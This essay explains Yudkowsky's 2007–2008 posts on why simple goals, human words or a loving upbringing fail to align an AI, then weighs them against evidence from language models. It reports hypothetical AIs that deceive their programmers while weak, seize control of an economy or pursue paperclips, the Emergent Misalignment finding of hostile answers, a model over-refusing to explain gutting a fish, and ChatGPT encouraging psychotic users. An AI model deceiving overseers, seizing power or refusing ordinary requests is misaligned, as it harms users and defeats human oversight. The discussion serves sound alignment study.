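# Yudkowsky's "Fake Utility Functions", "Detached Lever Fallacy" and "Dreams of AI Design"

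## The four posts and the ideas they rely on

*Fake Utility Functions*, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, *Detached Lever Fallacy* and *Dreams of AI Design* are short essays on artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer. He posted them in 2007 and 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The blog was about errors in human reasoning. All four essays are about how to make a very capable AI pursue what its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue. Researchers now call this problem alignment; Yudkowsky called it Friendly AI. The essays argue against giving the AI one simple goal, raising it like a child, or predicting it by imagining a human mind in its place, and against the habits of thought behind these quick answers. They don't offer a solution.

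Yudkowsky was 28 when the series began and worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) had described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. People interested in the subject brought him their own answers, and many believed they had found a single goal that would make everything turn out well once somebody programmed it in. "Friendly AI is an extremely tough problem so people solve it extremely fast," he wrote in *Fake Utility Functions*. The idea came from two psychologists. Norman Maier advised groups to discuss a problem thoroughly before proposing solutions, and Robyn Dawes, who used this rule with groups he led, observed that people rush to solutions most when the problem is hard.

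Most of these people stay anonymous in the posts, but Yudkowsky did name Bill Hibbard in *Magical Categories* (August 2008). Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then take that happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might meet its goal with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that nobody should assume an implementation too poor to make distinctions that are trivial to any human. Yudkowsky seldom discusses such replies at length in the posts.

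Yudkowsky also took some of the blame. In his early writing he had used the word "supergoal" for an agent's ultimate goal. He meant "super" in the sense of "parent", the goal from which the others descend, but some readers went looking for the greatest goal of all. He had also once trusted a bad design of his own, a goal system he drew up in 1997. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (September 2008), he recalled taking six years to realize that the system, so far as it was coherent at all, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools: computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

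### Publication

*Fake Utility Functions* appeared on 6 December 2007. The other three followed in the summer of 2008: *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* on 25 June, *Detached Lever Fallacy* on 31 July and *Dreams of AI Design* on 26 August. (For the last of these, GreaterWrong's 2008 archive, which shows times in UTC, has 27 August, a few minutes past four in the morning.)

Many people know the essays in a different order, from the e-book of Yudkowsky's blog writing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2015, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Its part *Fake Preferences* opens with three other posts, "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)", "Fake Selfishness" and "Fake Morality", and puts the essay on the design space of minds last, although he wrote it second. The essays look like one continuous argument in the book, but on the blog more than six months separated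 the essay on simple goals from the next of the four, and the three from 2008 belonged to a long series of posts about what morality is. For instance, the essay on the design space of minds came out the day before "No Universally Compelling Arguments", which builds on it.

### Why the essay on simple goals came late

Yudkowsky had meant to publish *Fake Utility Functions* on 1 November 2007. He explained the delay in a post jokingly titled *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, which is essentially an annotated list of everything he found he had to explain first.

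Yudkowsky wanted an example of people misjudging what a simple criterion implies, and the best real one he knew came from the theory of group selection in biology. He planned to mention it in passing, but it needed its own post, and a few hours into writing that post he was still introducing evolution. The introduction became several posts. Then he saw that he had never explained why a simple goal would not be enough for people, which led him to evolutionary psychology and the claim that evolution left humans with many separate desires and no general wish to spread their genes. He also had not distinguished wanting a thing for its own sake from wanting it as a means, or addressed how people talk about wishes as if "Get my mother out of that burning building!" contained all the motives that shape a human rescue.

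The last group of posts concerned the "affective death spiral", Yudkowsky's term for what happens when someone falls in love with an idea. Feeling good about the idea makes the next flattering claim about it easier to accept, and accepting that claim strengthens the feeling. A person in this state finds nicer and nicer things to say about the One Great Principle and never looks for a case where it gives a terrible result. To explain the spiral, Yudkowsky first had to explain the affect heuristic (judging things by how one feels about them) and the halo effect (assuming that whatever is good in one respect is good in others).

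### Group selection

The argument about simple goals relies on an example from biology. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (7 November 2007), Yudkowsky writes that before 1966 serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, believed that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2023) gives the same account of Wynne-Edwards in *On the False Allure of Group Selection*. Wynne-Edwards thought that selection among groups favoured animals that limited their own reproduction, so that the local population stayed within what the environment could support.

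But restraint benefits everyone nearby. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the foxes that did not hold back eat the spared rabbits and leave more descendants. Restraint can spread only if its benefits fall mostly on other restrainers. Yudkowsky states the condition as C/B < F_ST, where C is the loss to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to those around it, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and a neighbour who gains. If a fox loses one surviving cub by holding back and its neighbours gain four, relatedness has to exceed one quarter.

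That can happen, but only under narrow conditions. Altruists and selfish animals coexist in a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, where restraint lowers an animal's fitness by 3%, all-altruist groups are twice as fit as all-selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups fill a fifth of the places left by deaths. The altruists disappear if the group size doubles to 50 or the fitness loss doubles to 6%.

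According to Yudkowsky, about a decade after the controversy, the biologist Michael J. Wade created in the laboratory the conditions that rarely occur in nature. He repeatedly selected the insect populations with the fewest adults. The adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than limiting their numbers peacefully. Cannibalism kept the groups small and also fed the adults that practiced it.

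In Yudkowsky's reading, the biologists started from a picture they found beautiful, nature in balance, and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. Once they found one, they never asked what else it might produce. The retelling is loose in places. He admits he has forgotten which species the original dispute concerned, and he uses foxes and rabbits as stand-ins. Readers also objected that many animals plainly limit their litters. He answered in an addendum that an animal may do better by laying four large eggs than eight small ones, so laying fewer is not a sacrifice.

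Group selection has since made a partial return. Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* reports that E. O. Wilson and David Sloan Wilson were rebranding it as multilevel selection, with guidelines they published in December 2007, the same month as *Fake Utility Functions*. In that post, Yudkowsky had already allowed for a revival "in drastically different form". The revival does little to weaken his example, because Wade's experiment was designed to make selection between groups strong and still produced a result nobody had hoped for.

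### Utility functions and values

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (15 November 2007), Yudkowsky illustrates it with a decision about whether to give penicillin to a sick sister. The function assigns one number to the outcome in which she lives and another to the outcome in which she dies.

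The agent's choice in this example depends on what the utility function includes. Suppose, using invented figures, that penicillin saves the sister with probability 0.90, while a second drug saves her with probability 0.95 but leaves half of the survivors deaf. If the function gives 1 to "lives" and 0 to "dies", penicillin has an expected utility of 0.90 and the second drug 0.95, so the agent picks the second drug. Now let the function give 10 to surviving with hearing, 6 to surviving deaf and 0 to dying. Penicillin has an expected utility of 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 and the second drug 0.475 × 10 + 0.475 × 6 = 7.6, so the agent picks penicillin. The calculation is correct in both cases, but the first function leaves out hearing. There is no mathematical limit on how many terms an author can include in a utility function.

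The agent in this example wants the sister's life for its own sake (terminal value) and penicillin only for what it leads to (instrumental value). If the agent learns that the infection is viral, the penicillin becomes worthless, but the sister's life matters as much as before. Yudkowsky compares the two kinds of value to two types of number in a programming language that never converts one into the other. Outcomes have utilities, and the agent must calculate the value of an action from those utilities and its beliefs about what the action will cause.

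Strictly speaking, humans probably don't have utility functions. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has preferences that no set of numbers can reproduce. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not regard humans as maximizers of expected utility. In the same discussion, a commenter named Roko gave the example of a three-line program that endlessly alternates between outputting A and B. No pair of utilities for A and B explains the switching. Another reader replied that one can assign utilities to whole histories instead, with 1 for the alternating history and 0 for all others. Roko agreed but said that by this method every agent trivially maximizes something, so the description is uninformative. It seems best to treat the utility function in these essays as a way of writing down a goal for a machine, and to leave open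 how well it describes a brain.

### Superintelligence and the paperclip maximizer

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky's concern with utility functions comes from combining them with the idea of superintelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes an intelligent system as one that steers the future using a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. The system is capable because of its model, and it steers toward whatever its utility function ranks highly. On this view, a capable system could have any utility function, including a foolish one.

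His standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. The paperclips stand for any goal that a person would find pointless. The example works because no term in the utility function refers to people. Caplan (2016), an economist and a sceptic about the danger, quotes Yudkowsky's short version, which is that the machine does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could use for paperclips, so it would make fewer of them if it left you alive. Caplan granted in reply that AIs are not "automatically nice". Yudkowsky later admitted that in 2001 he had not been sure such a superintelligence was possible.

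### AI in 2008

The AI systems Yudkowsky had in mind were very different from today's. Many researchers still built programs around knowledge typed in by hand. *Detached Lever Fallacy* describes "semantic networks", lists of statements such as "apple is-a fruit" and "fruit is-a food", as still quite popular. Chess programs searched through trees of possible moves. Methods that learn from data already filtered spam and translated text, but each did a narrow job. Only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks, and *Dreams of AI Design* mocks people who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. The first large language models came about ten years later. These are neural networks that first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, and are then trained further as assistants or agents. When Yudkowsky wrote that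 a programmer would have to put some trait into an AI deliberately, he had no example of a machine that had picked up much human behaviour from human writing.

### What each essay claims

*Fake Utility Functions* argues that no simple goal can stand in for everything people value, and that people who think they have found one are letting their other values decide what it recommends. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* argues that possible minds vary so widely that almost no statement is true of all of them. *Detached Lever Fallacy* argues that words and a loving upbringing work on children because of inherited machinery, which an AI will lack unless someone builds it. *Dreams of AI Design* argues that nobody understands how to build a mind until they can predict what it does from its parts, without imagining themselves in its place.

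In an addendum to "Fake Utility Functions", Yudkowsky wrote that his readers were not yet ready to discuss Friendly AI as such, and that the post was "only about why simple utility functions fail to compress our values".

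## Giving an AI one simple goal

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky argues against people who wanted to program a superintelligence to maximize one thing and expected everything else that people care about to follow from it. His early use of the word "supergoal" had encouraged some of them to look for a single principle. He thinks a utility function that captured human values would need a great many terms.

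A mother does not love her daughter because she has worked out that love serves some further end. The same goes for the daughter's love for her mother, and for the love between a man and a woman. Yudkowsky calls these separate desires "shards". Natural selection explains why people have them, but people don't derive one from another. (His list leaves out love between two women or two men, as a lesbian reader pointed out in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*. That rather supports him, since it shows how easily a list of values comes out too short.)

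According to Yudkowsky, a superintelligence with every human value except one could still bring about something worse than death. His example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots guard people from harm so thoroughly that nobody may do anything for themselves. The robots' goals leave out the value people place on running their own lives. Some omissions, such as the taste of liquorice, would presumably matter much less, so the argument requires only that some omissions are disastrous and that nobody can reliably list them. Yudkowsky returned to this in "Value is Fragile" (2009), where a future without boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever, and in a 2011 paper on complex value systems.

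### Complexity

Some people proposed complexity to Yudkowsky as the goal. If he asked what would happen to mothers' love, they answered that the AI would see how complicated the relationship between parent and child is, and so would encourage mothers to love their children.

An AI searching for the most complex arrangement of matter would check whether anything was more complex than a family. The standard mathematical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. By this measure, random noise is more complex than any family of the same size, because noise has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. An AI maximizing Kolmogorov complexity would therefore have a reason to replace mothers and daughters with noise. Yudkowsky doesn't say which measure he has in mind. A defender of the goal could choose one that rewards structure over noise,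 but would then have to find out what scores highest on it.

The people Yudkowsky met also defended their goal backwards, arguing that complexity is good because it will protect mothers' love. Someone who valued only complexity would defend mothers' love by showing that it makes the world more complex, and would give it up if something else added more complexity. So these people value love and treat complexity as a means to it, without checking that it works. Their utility function is "fake" because they name one goal but use other values to decide what to say it recommends. Yudkowsky compares this to defending selfishness on the ground that it benefits society. He thinks the affective death spiral keeps people from noticing, because complexity seems nicer when someone says it leads to love, but not when someone says love matters only because it is complex.

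A person could pass the test by accepting every consequence of the one goal, however strange, and the goal would then be sincere. Yudkowsky jokingly imagines someone whose one goal is bananas and who really does say that sex is good only when it leads to bananas. He answers that this person at least won't convince anyone else. One reader called that a poor argument, since human biases might also stop people from accepting a correct theory. Another remarked, sixteen years after the post, that maximizing the rate of entropy creation had become popular with Silicon Valley investors.

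### Happiness

Happiness is a harder case than complexity, because serious philosophers hold that it is the only thing good in itself. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would not take them. Stock replied that they would be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky said that this was possible too, and that he would therefore make sure never to take them.

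If Yudkowsky valued only happiness, the pill would be an improvement. But he wants an actual discovery and someone to enjoy it, and he finds that neither has full value without the other. For example, he would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a room nobody ever entered. To reduce every value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts, not just that it plays a part in most human decisions or even that it is the most important consequence of all of them.

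The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions* that this shows only what people aim at. The kind of utilitarian he was defending says that happiness is what makes a person's life go well, whether or not that person wants it. Ord gave the example of someone whose brain malfunctions and who sincerely tries to lose friends, knowledge and pleasure. That person values the loss, but it does them no good. Yudkowsky asked why he should listen to someone who told him that only happiness was good for him, when he regarded refusing the pill as an important moral decision. Ord answered that they had so far only exchanged intuitions, and that neither was ahead.

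Ord seems right about the ethics. A thought experiment about one man's refusal does not refute a theory that predicts such refusals and implies they are mistakes. But Ord also wrote that he would have strong reservations about putting happiness into an AI, given his own uncertainty and the harm a mistake could do. The proposal requires a theory of the good that is both plausible and safe to give to a machine that never reconsiders it, and Ord didn't claim that happiness would be safe to use this way.

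### Love

Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal sounds less simple. His machines would be trained to read happiness in people's faces and voices, and their basic emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". Yudkowsky's objection about smiley faces comes from his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter compares Hibbard's machine to a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified the researchers' photographs perfectly but failed on the Pentagon's. In the researchers' photographs, tanks appeared only on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds.

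Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) objects that a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard says reinforcement learning is only a framework for separating an AI's motives from its means.

*Magical Categories* gives a longer answer to Hibbard's other point, that a superintelligence would not confuse a smiley face with a person. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such pictures. A concept such as "smile" sorts every picture into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A hundred labelled pictures settle only a hundred of those yes-or-no answers. Which concept the machine learns therefore depends on how it generalizes, and nothing guarantees that it generalizes as its makers would. Yudkowsky thinks a person rejects the microscopic smiley face at once because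 they already know it isn't what they want.

This part of the argument has turned out to be a poor forecast of what machines can recognize. Current models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person, and Yudkowsky admits that the tank story may not be true. His other objection applies even if the machine's idea of a human smile matches Hibbard's exactly. The machine can get smiles only by pleasing people while it is weak, but once it is strong enough, it can wire faces into permanent smiles and make more such faces. One reader added that a machine counting future smiles would gain almost nothing from the few it got early on, so its main reason to behave well at first would be to deceive its programmers. In 2004 Hibbard changed the plan so that expressions of human agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce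 things that looked to it like programmers saying yes.

Later proposals kept love as the goal but dropped smiles. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested giving AI maternal instincts, and the philosopher Prinzing gives the fullest defence of love as a goal in *Friendly superintelligent AI*. He wants people to instruct an AI to love humanity when its ability is roughly human, and to let its understanding of love deepen as it becomes more intelligent. He means compassion and the love between close friends and family members, rather than romantic love or attachment to one individual. He cites psychological studies in which people across cultures named trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love. In one study, people found it contradictory to say that somebody loved a person but didn't care about that person's well-being for its own sake.

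Prinzing's AI loves everyone equally, so it won't hurt one person to please another who hates them. It also won't simply do as people ask. If Bea wants a house by the sea and the AI thinks the house would be bad for her, it may refuse. That comes close to "With Folded Hands", but Prinzing tries to avoid the same outcome by claiming that autonomy is itself part of well-being. He also notes that love limits what one may do, since nobody who killed a healthy man for his organs could plausibly say they had loved him. So the word "love" has to include autonomy, honesty, respect and a ban on certain killings, as well as a definition of who counts as a person, which Prinzing would perhaps leave to the AI. He admits that nobody can spell out the procedure people follow when they act lovingly, and he assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of teaching an AI what such words mean. His goal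 is simple to state only because English speakers already know most of what it includes.

### How far can values be compressed?

Yudkowsky ends *Fake Utility Functions* by saying that nobody can compress a human morality into a simple utility function, just as nobody can compress a large file into ten bits.

The claim about the file follows from counting. Ten bits can take 2^10 = 1,024 values, so a ten-bit code can pick out at most 1,024 files, or 1,024 moralities. More generally, there are 2^n strings of n bits. Shortening one by more than k bits requires a program shorter than n − k bits that outputs it, and there are only 2^(n−k) − 1 programs that short. Each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 1 string in 2^k can be shortened by that much. For k = 20, this is fewer than one in a million.

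But this result is about most strings, and human values weren't picked at random. The first million digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program prints them all. A compact rule might similarly produce the great variety of human judgements, and counting can't rule that out. Yudkowsky thinks otherwise because of evolutionary psychology. He argues that natural selection produced many desires, each because it helped our ancestors in some particular way, and never tied them together with a general principle. The analogy with computer files adds no evidence for this claim, which is about biology and the brain.

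Some readers accepted the biology but still wanted a simple theory. One suggested that people who tried to compress their morality would often find that they should change it to fit the shorter version. Another compared ethics to physics, where scientists prefer a simple law and attribute the scatter in their measurements to error. On that view, the fact that people's wants are messy is not evidence against a simple truth about what they ought to want. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, but he said he would be very surprised by a valid argument that led to happiness alone, and that the mere possibility of one gave him no reason to act on it now.

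### Obedience and the short pointer

If nobody can write human values down, an obvious alternative is an AI that does what people tell it. A reader called Roland suggested first building an obedient AI that only answers questions, then asking it how to build a friendly one. Stuart Armstrong replied with an imagined conversation in which people ask the AI whether a planned economy could make everyone richer. It says yes, so they ask it to design one, and the design needs the AI to manage the details. A few years later the AI controls the whole economy, though it has only answered questions. Another reader objected that this AI has no desire to rule. Armstrong answered that it might still want power as a means to something else, and that anyone who could be sure it never would had already built a harmless AI. He also doubted that obedience was simple. Unless the AI should obey every order from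 everyone, somebody has to specify whose orders count and when, which he thought was nearly as hard as defining "friendly".

Literal obedience also causes trouble. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a machine that steers events toward whatever future its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, so the user wishes for her to be farther from its centre. The machine can grant this by throwing her out of the building. The machine also avoids any future in which somebody presses its Emergency Regret Button. A burning beam then falls on the user and kills them before they can reach the button.

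Probably the best objection to *Fake Utility Functions* came from a later commenter, who argued that the AI needs only the goal of interpreting instructions correctly. An AI with that goal would look for ambiguities, ask questions and learn as much about human morality as each instruction requires. It would need a great deal of machinery to understand language, but a dangerous AI would have that machinery anyway, so the goal would add little complexity.

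In information theory, K(V) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a person's values V, and K(V | M) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can consult a model of the world M. If M already contains a good description of people, K(V | M) can be tiny even though K(V) is enormous. Picking one concept from a numbered list of a million, for example, takes only 20 bits. According to the objection, K(V) is not the amount of information the programmer has to supply, even if Yudkowsky's claim about K(V) is right.

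Yudkowsky's side had already granted that a rule for learning human values might well be much shorter than the values themselves, in an article on Arbital, a website for explaining alignment ideas. The article added that, as of 2017, nobody had proposed a formal version of such a rule that survived criticism. The commenter also granted, in the same thread, that an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it.

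### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed that point in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). A superintelligence would understand what its makers meant. But they have to give it goals while it is still too weak to understand their intentions, and it will keep pursuing those goals after it learns that its makers intended something else. Greater intelligence doesn't correct the goals, because nearly any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis).

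Language models then came to understand a good deal about human values before anyone had built a superintelligence. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. He claimed they had described two problems: writing down a function that measures how good any outcome is, and making an AI care about that function. He thought the first was turning out easier than expected, because GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person and gave its judgements openly, where a programmer could use them. He didn't accuse them of thinking that an AI would fail to understand people. As evidence that they had once thought the first problem hard, he cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of the institute, who called it "pretty realistic" that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods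 the room when told to fill a cauldron.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He argued that the complexity of wishes mattered because somebody has to get all of it into the AI's goals, which is a different and harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions.

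Yudkowsky's older writing supports both Barnett and Bensinger. In 2001 he distinguished an AI that can learn friendliness from one that wants to learn it, and said that only the wanting was a problem special to Friendly AI. Yet in 2008, in *Magical Categories*, he called the real problem "one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", which no set of training examples can fully mark out. Barnett could fairly read that as a prediction that those boundaries would be hard to convey. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

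One reader summed up Barnett's side as code that says to call GPT and ask it what's good, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Another reader pointed out that the person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself and share all the AI's knowledge. That seems right, and it makes a short pointer to a language model much more useful than the phone call.

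Someone still has to make the AI follow the pointer. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI pursuing "what is good" would behave nearly the same in training as one pursuing "what the graders will approve of". One reader granted that only complexity relative to the AI's knowledge matters, and concluded that the result depends on which of the goals that perform well is simplest for the training process to find. That goal may not be the intended one. Others questioned whether anybody could say that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them, since nobody had a test to distinguish the two.

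Developers use neither a single goal nor a hand-written utility function. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude partly on a long plain-English document it calls a constitution. This relies on the model having already learned what the words mean.

### Evidence from language models

An experiment in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025) bears on whether a model's knowledge of good and bad governs what it does. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security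 class, the training did not have this effect. The flawed code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly harm a user.

This result fits poorly with the picture of values as a thousand unconnected shards. If bad traits are linked inside a model, good ones may be too, and training could then change many of them at once. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the result a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They doubt that the direction the model has learned is goodness itself. It might give too much weight to social consensus, for example, and they mention a model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also doubt that a model with a concept of goodness is necessarily driven by it, since light training can make a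 model profess either virtue or vice. The experiment supports this second doubt better, because 6,000 examples were enough to turn a helpful assistant into one that wished people harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example from ordinary use. When asked, ChatGPT answers that nobody should egg on a person who is psychotic, yet in other conversations it eggs such people on. This anecdote shows that there is a gap between judgement and conduct, but not how large it is.

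That is close to what Bensinger described, in a system far short of superintelligence. The model can make the moral judgement and still act against it. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with how easily a language model switches personas. In their view, the important thing is which drives inside the model select the persona, and nobody knows how to train an AI to reliably pursue one particular concept, such as goodness. A short pointer to human values would be of little use if the model followed it in one conversation and ignored it in the next.

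## Teaching an AI with human words and a loving upbringing

People who doubted that anybody could write down a good goal had another suggestion for Yudkowsky: build a baby AI, give it kind parents, and let it learn goodness the way children do. He replied in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, whose title refers to an old science fiction series he knew only from "some guy at a science fiction convention". The heroes have to steer around asteroids, while the aliens can dematerialize their ships and fly straight through. When the heroes capture an alien ship, their captain finds a lever on its bridge and decides that it must be what makes the ship dematerialize. He pries it off and takes it home, and from then on his own ship can dematerialize too.

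In real life the lever would do nothing, because it only switches on machinery elsewhere in the alien ship. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they give an AI human words or propose to give it a human childhood.

### Words in a knowledge base

His first example is the semantic network, with entries such as "apple is-a fruit". When a person reads the word "apple", it sets off machinery in the brain that lets them recognise apples from new angles and in odd colours, and know how to hold, cut and eat one. The program has only the five letters and some links to other words. Yudkowsky expects that silicon can understand apples if carbon can, but somebody has to study the brain's machinery and build an equivalent.

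Yudkowsky credits the AI researcher Drew McDermott with an earlier version of the point. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned that the field was always close to crackpottery. One of his complaints was that a programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove. McDermott wanted the programmer to call it G0034 and see if he could still convince anyone that it understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later included them in her list of fallacies about AI.

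Yudkowsky repeats another of McDermott's tests in *Truly Part of You*. A network contains the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the statement becomes "happiness is a G1073", which looks much less impressive. Yudkowsky would replace all the English names. The entries about apples then become "G1 is-a G2", "G2 is-a G3" and "G2 is-a G4". The program can still infer that G1 is a G3 and a G4. But "poodle is-a dog", "dog is-a mammal" and "dog is-a pet" would become the same three entries, so nothing in the program is about apples rather than poodles.

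The mistake is easy to make because people can see the lever but not the machinery it operates. Most people don't know they have a temporal cortex, where the brain stores what apples look like. They also hear "apple" only some of the time, while the machinery for recognising apples is always on, so they never notice what happens without it. For the same reason, people say that a match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen.

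### Words in a language model

McDermott's test applies to a large language model from the start, because the model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number with no suggestive name. Any meaning has to come from what the model learns about those numbers in training.

For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features became active inside it. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept. The same features for smallness and for opposites appeared in all three languages. They activated a feature for largeness, and the model then produced the word for it in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt,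 the model gave a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages.

These replacements had to be several times stronger than the natural activity, and the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Still, "small", "petit" and "小" activate the same features inside the model, and changing those features changes the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages is also more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations even in models whose training text had no dominant language, which suggests that models don't simply translate everything into English, their most common language.

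So the word does have machinery behind it in these models, though it differs from a reader's. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of 4,442 words with people's ratings from earlier studies. For how pleasant a word is, both models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.90. For how much a word involves the feet and legs, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. One would expect this pattern from Yudkowsky's remarks about touching and slicing apples. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most on ratings related to vision, but OpenAI had published too little about the two models to show that the images were the reason.

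Newer models still differ from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a list of 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked what came to mind. The models mentioned feelings and other inner states less often than people do and gave more verbal associations. Their answers correlated with people's at 0.37 at best, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, and larger models did no better. When the researchers asked the models to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch, morality and so on, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have learned these connections but don't use them as people do. Another possibility is that an assistant in the habit of giving tidy answers will list dictionary-like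 associations regardless of what it has learned about justice.

### Kind parents

Yudkowsky argues that the proposal to raise an AI has the same flaw. Kind parents are the lever, and the child's brain is the machinery. Comparing well-treated children with badly treated ones can't show what the same treatment would do to something without a child's brain. Upbringing seems to fully explain how children turn out because parents differ while children's brains are broadly alike.

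Yudkowsky explains this with the example of animal fur. An animal that always grows a thick coat needs genes that build the coat. An animal that grows one only in cold weather needs those genes too, plus others that build a cold sensor and connect it to the coat, so the conditional response takes more genetic machinery. But someone who puts the animal in a cold room and sees fur appear may think the cold alone produced it.

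Yudkowsky thinks children absorb culture through evolved responses of this kind. A fish lacks them, he says, so it could not be raised as a Mormon. When the adults around them speak a makeshift mixture of languages, children grow up speaking a creole, a full language with grammar that the adults' speech lacked, so they are not simply copying their surroundings. The Soviet Union, he says, could not raise selfless workers with posters and indoctrination, because no known childhood makes humans selfless. Even the tendency to return kindness for kindness is conditional. Too much indulgence can spoil a child, and many abused children grow up to be decent adults.

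An AI would have none of these responses unless somebody built them in. Yudkowsky also thinks it would be foolish to copy the human ones, since children test limits by breaking them, while an AI could just ask where the limits are. A programmer who wanted an AI to become kind in response to kind parents would have to know how to build kindness and then also make it depend on the parents. It would be easier to make the AI kind whatever its parents were like. A paperclip maximizer with loving parents would learn a lot about love but keep making paperclips, because nothing in its design would make it care about anyone in response to being loved.

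Some evidence comes from animals. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, points out that people have lovingly raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families, and that these stories often end in terrible injuries.

The comparison with fur works less well for things that are learned. Cold weather contains no instructions for making a coat, so the genes have to supply them all. But a child who learns Finnish has no Finnish words in their genes. Similarly, a program that copies whatever it reads can have low Kolmogorov complexity even if it ends up storing a library. A conditional response can therefore be much simpler than its result, as long as the environment supplies the result. Yudkowsky grants that some information has to come from the environment, but says the major problem is structuring the AI's response so that the AI ends up in the desired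 state. A program that only copies wouldn't solve that problem, because it would copy cruelty as readily as kindness.

### Responses that nobody wrote

Yudkowsky asks whether programmers are really going to write, line by line, the code that makes an AI hate them when it has low status. He thought that such a response "would have to be explicitly programmed". This part of the essay fits modern AI worst. Developers of a language model write a training procedure rather than the model's responses, and the model develops its own ways of predicting text, most of which the developers don't understand.

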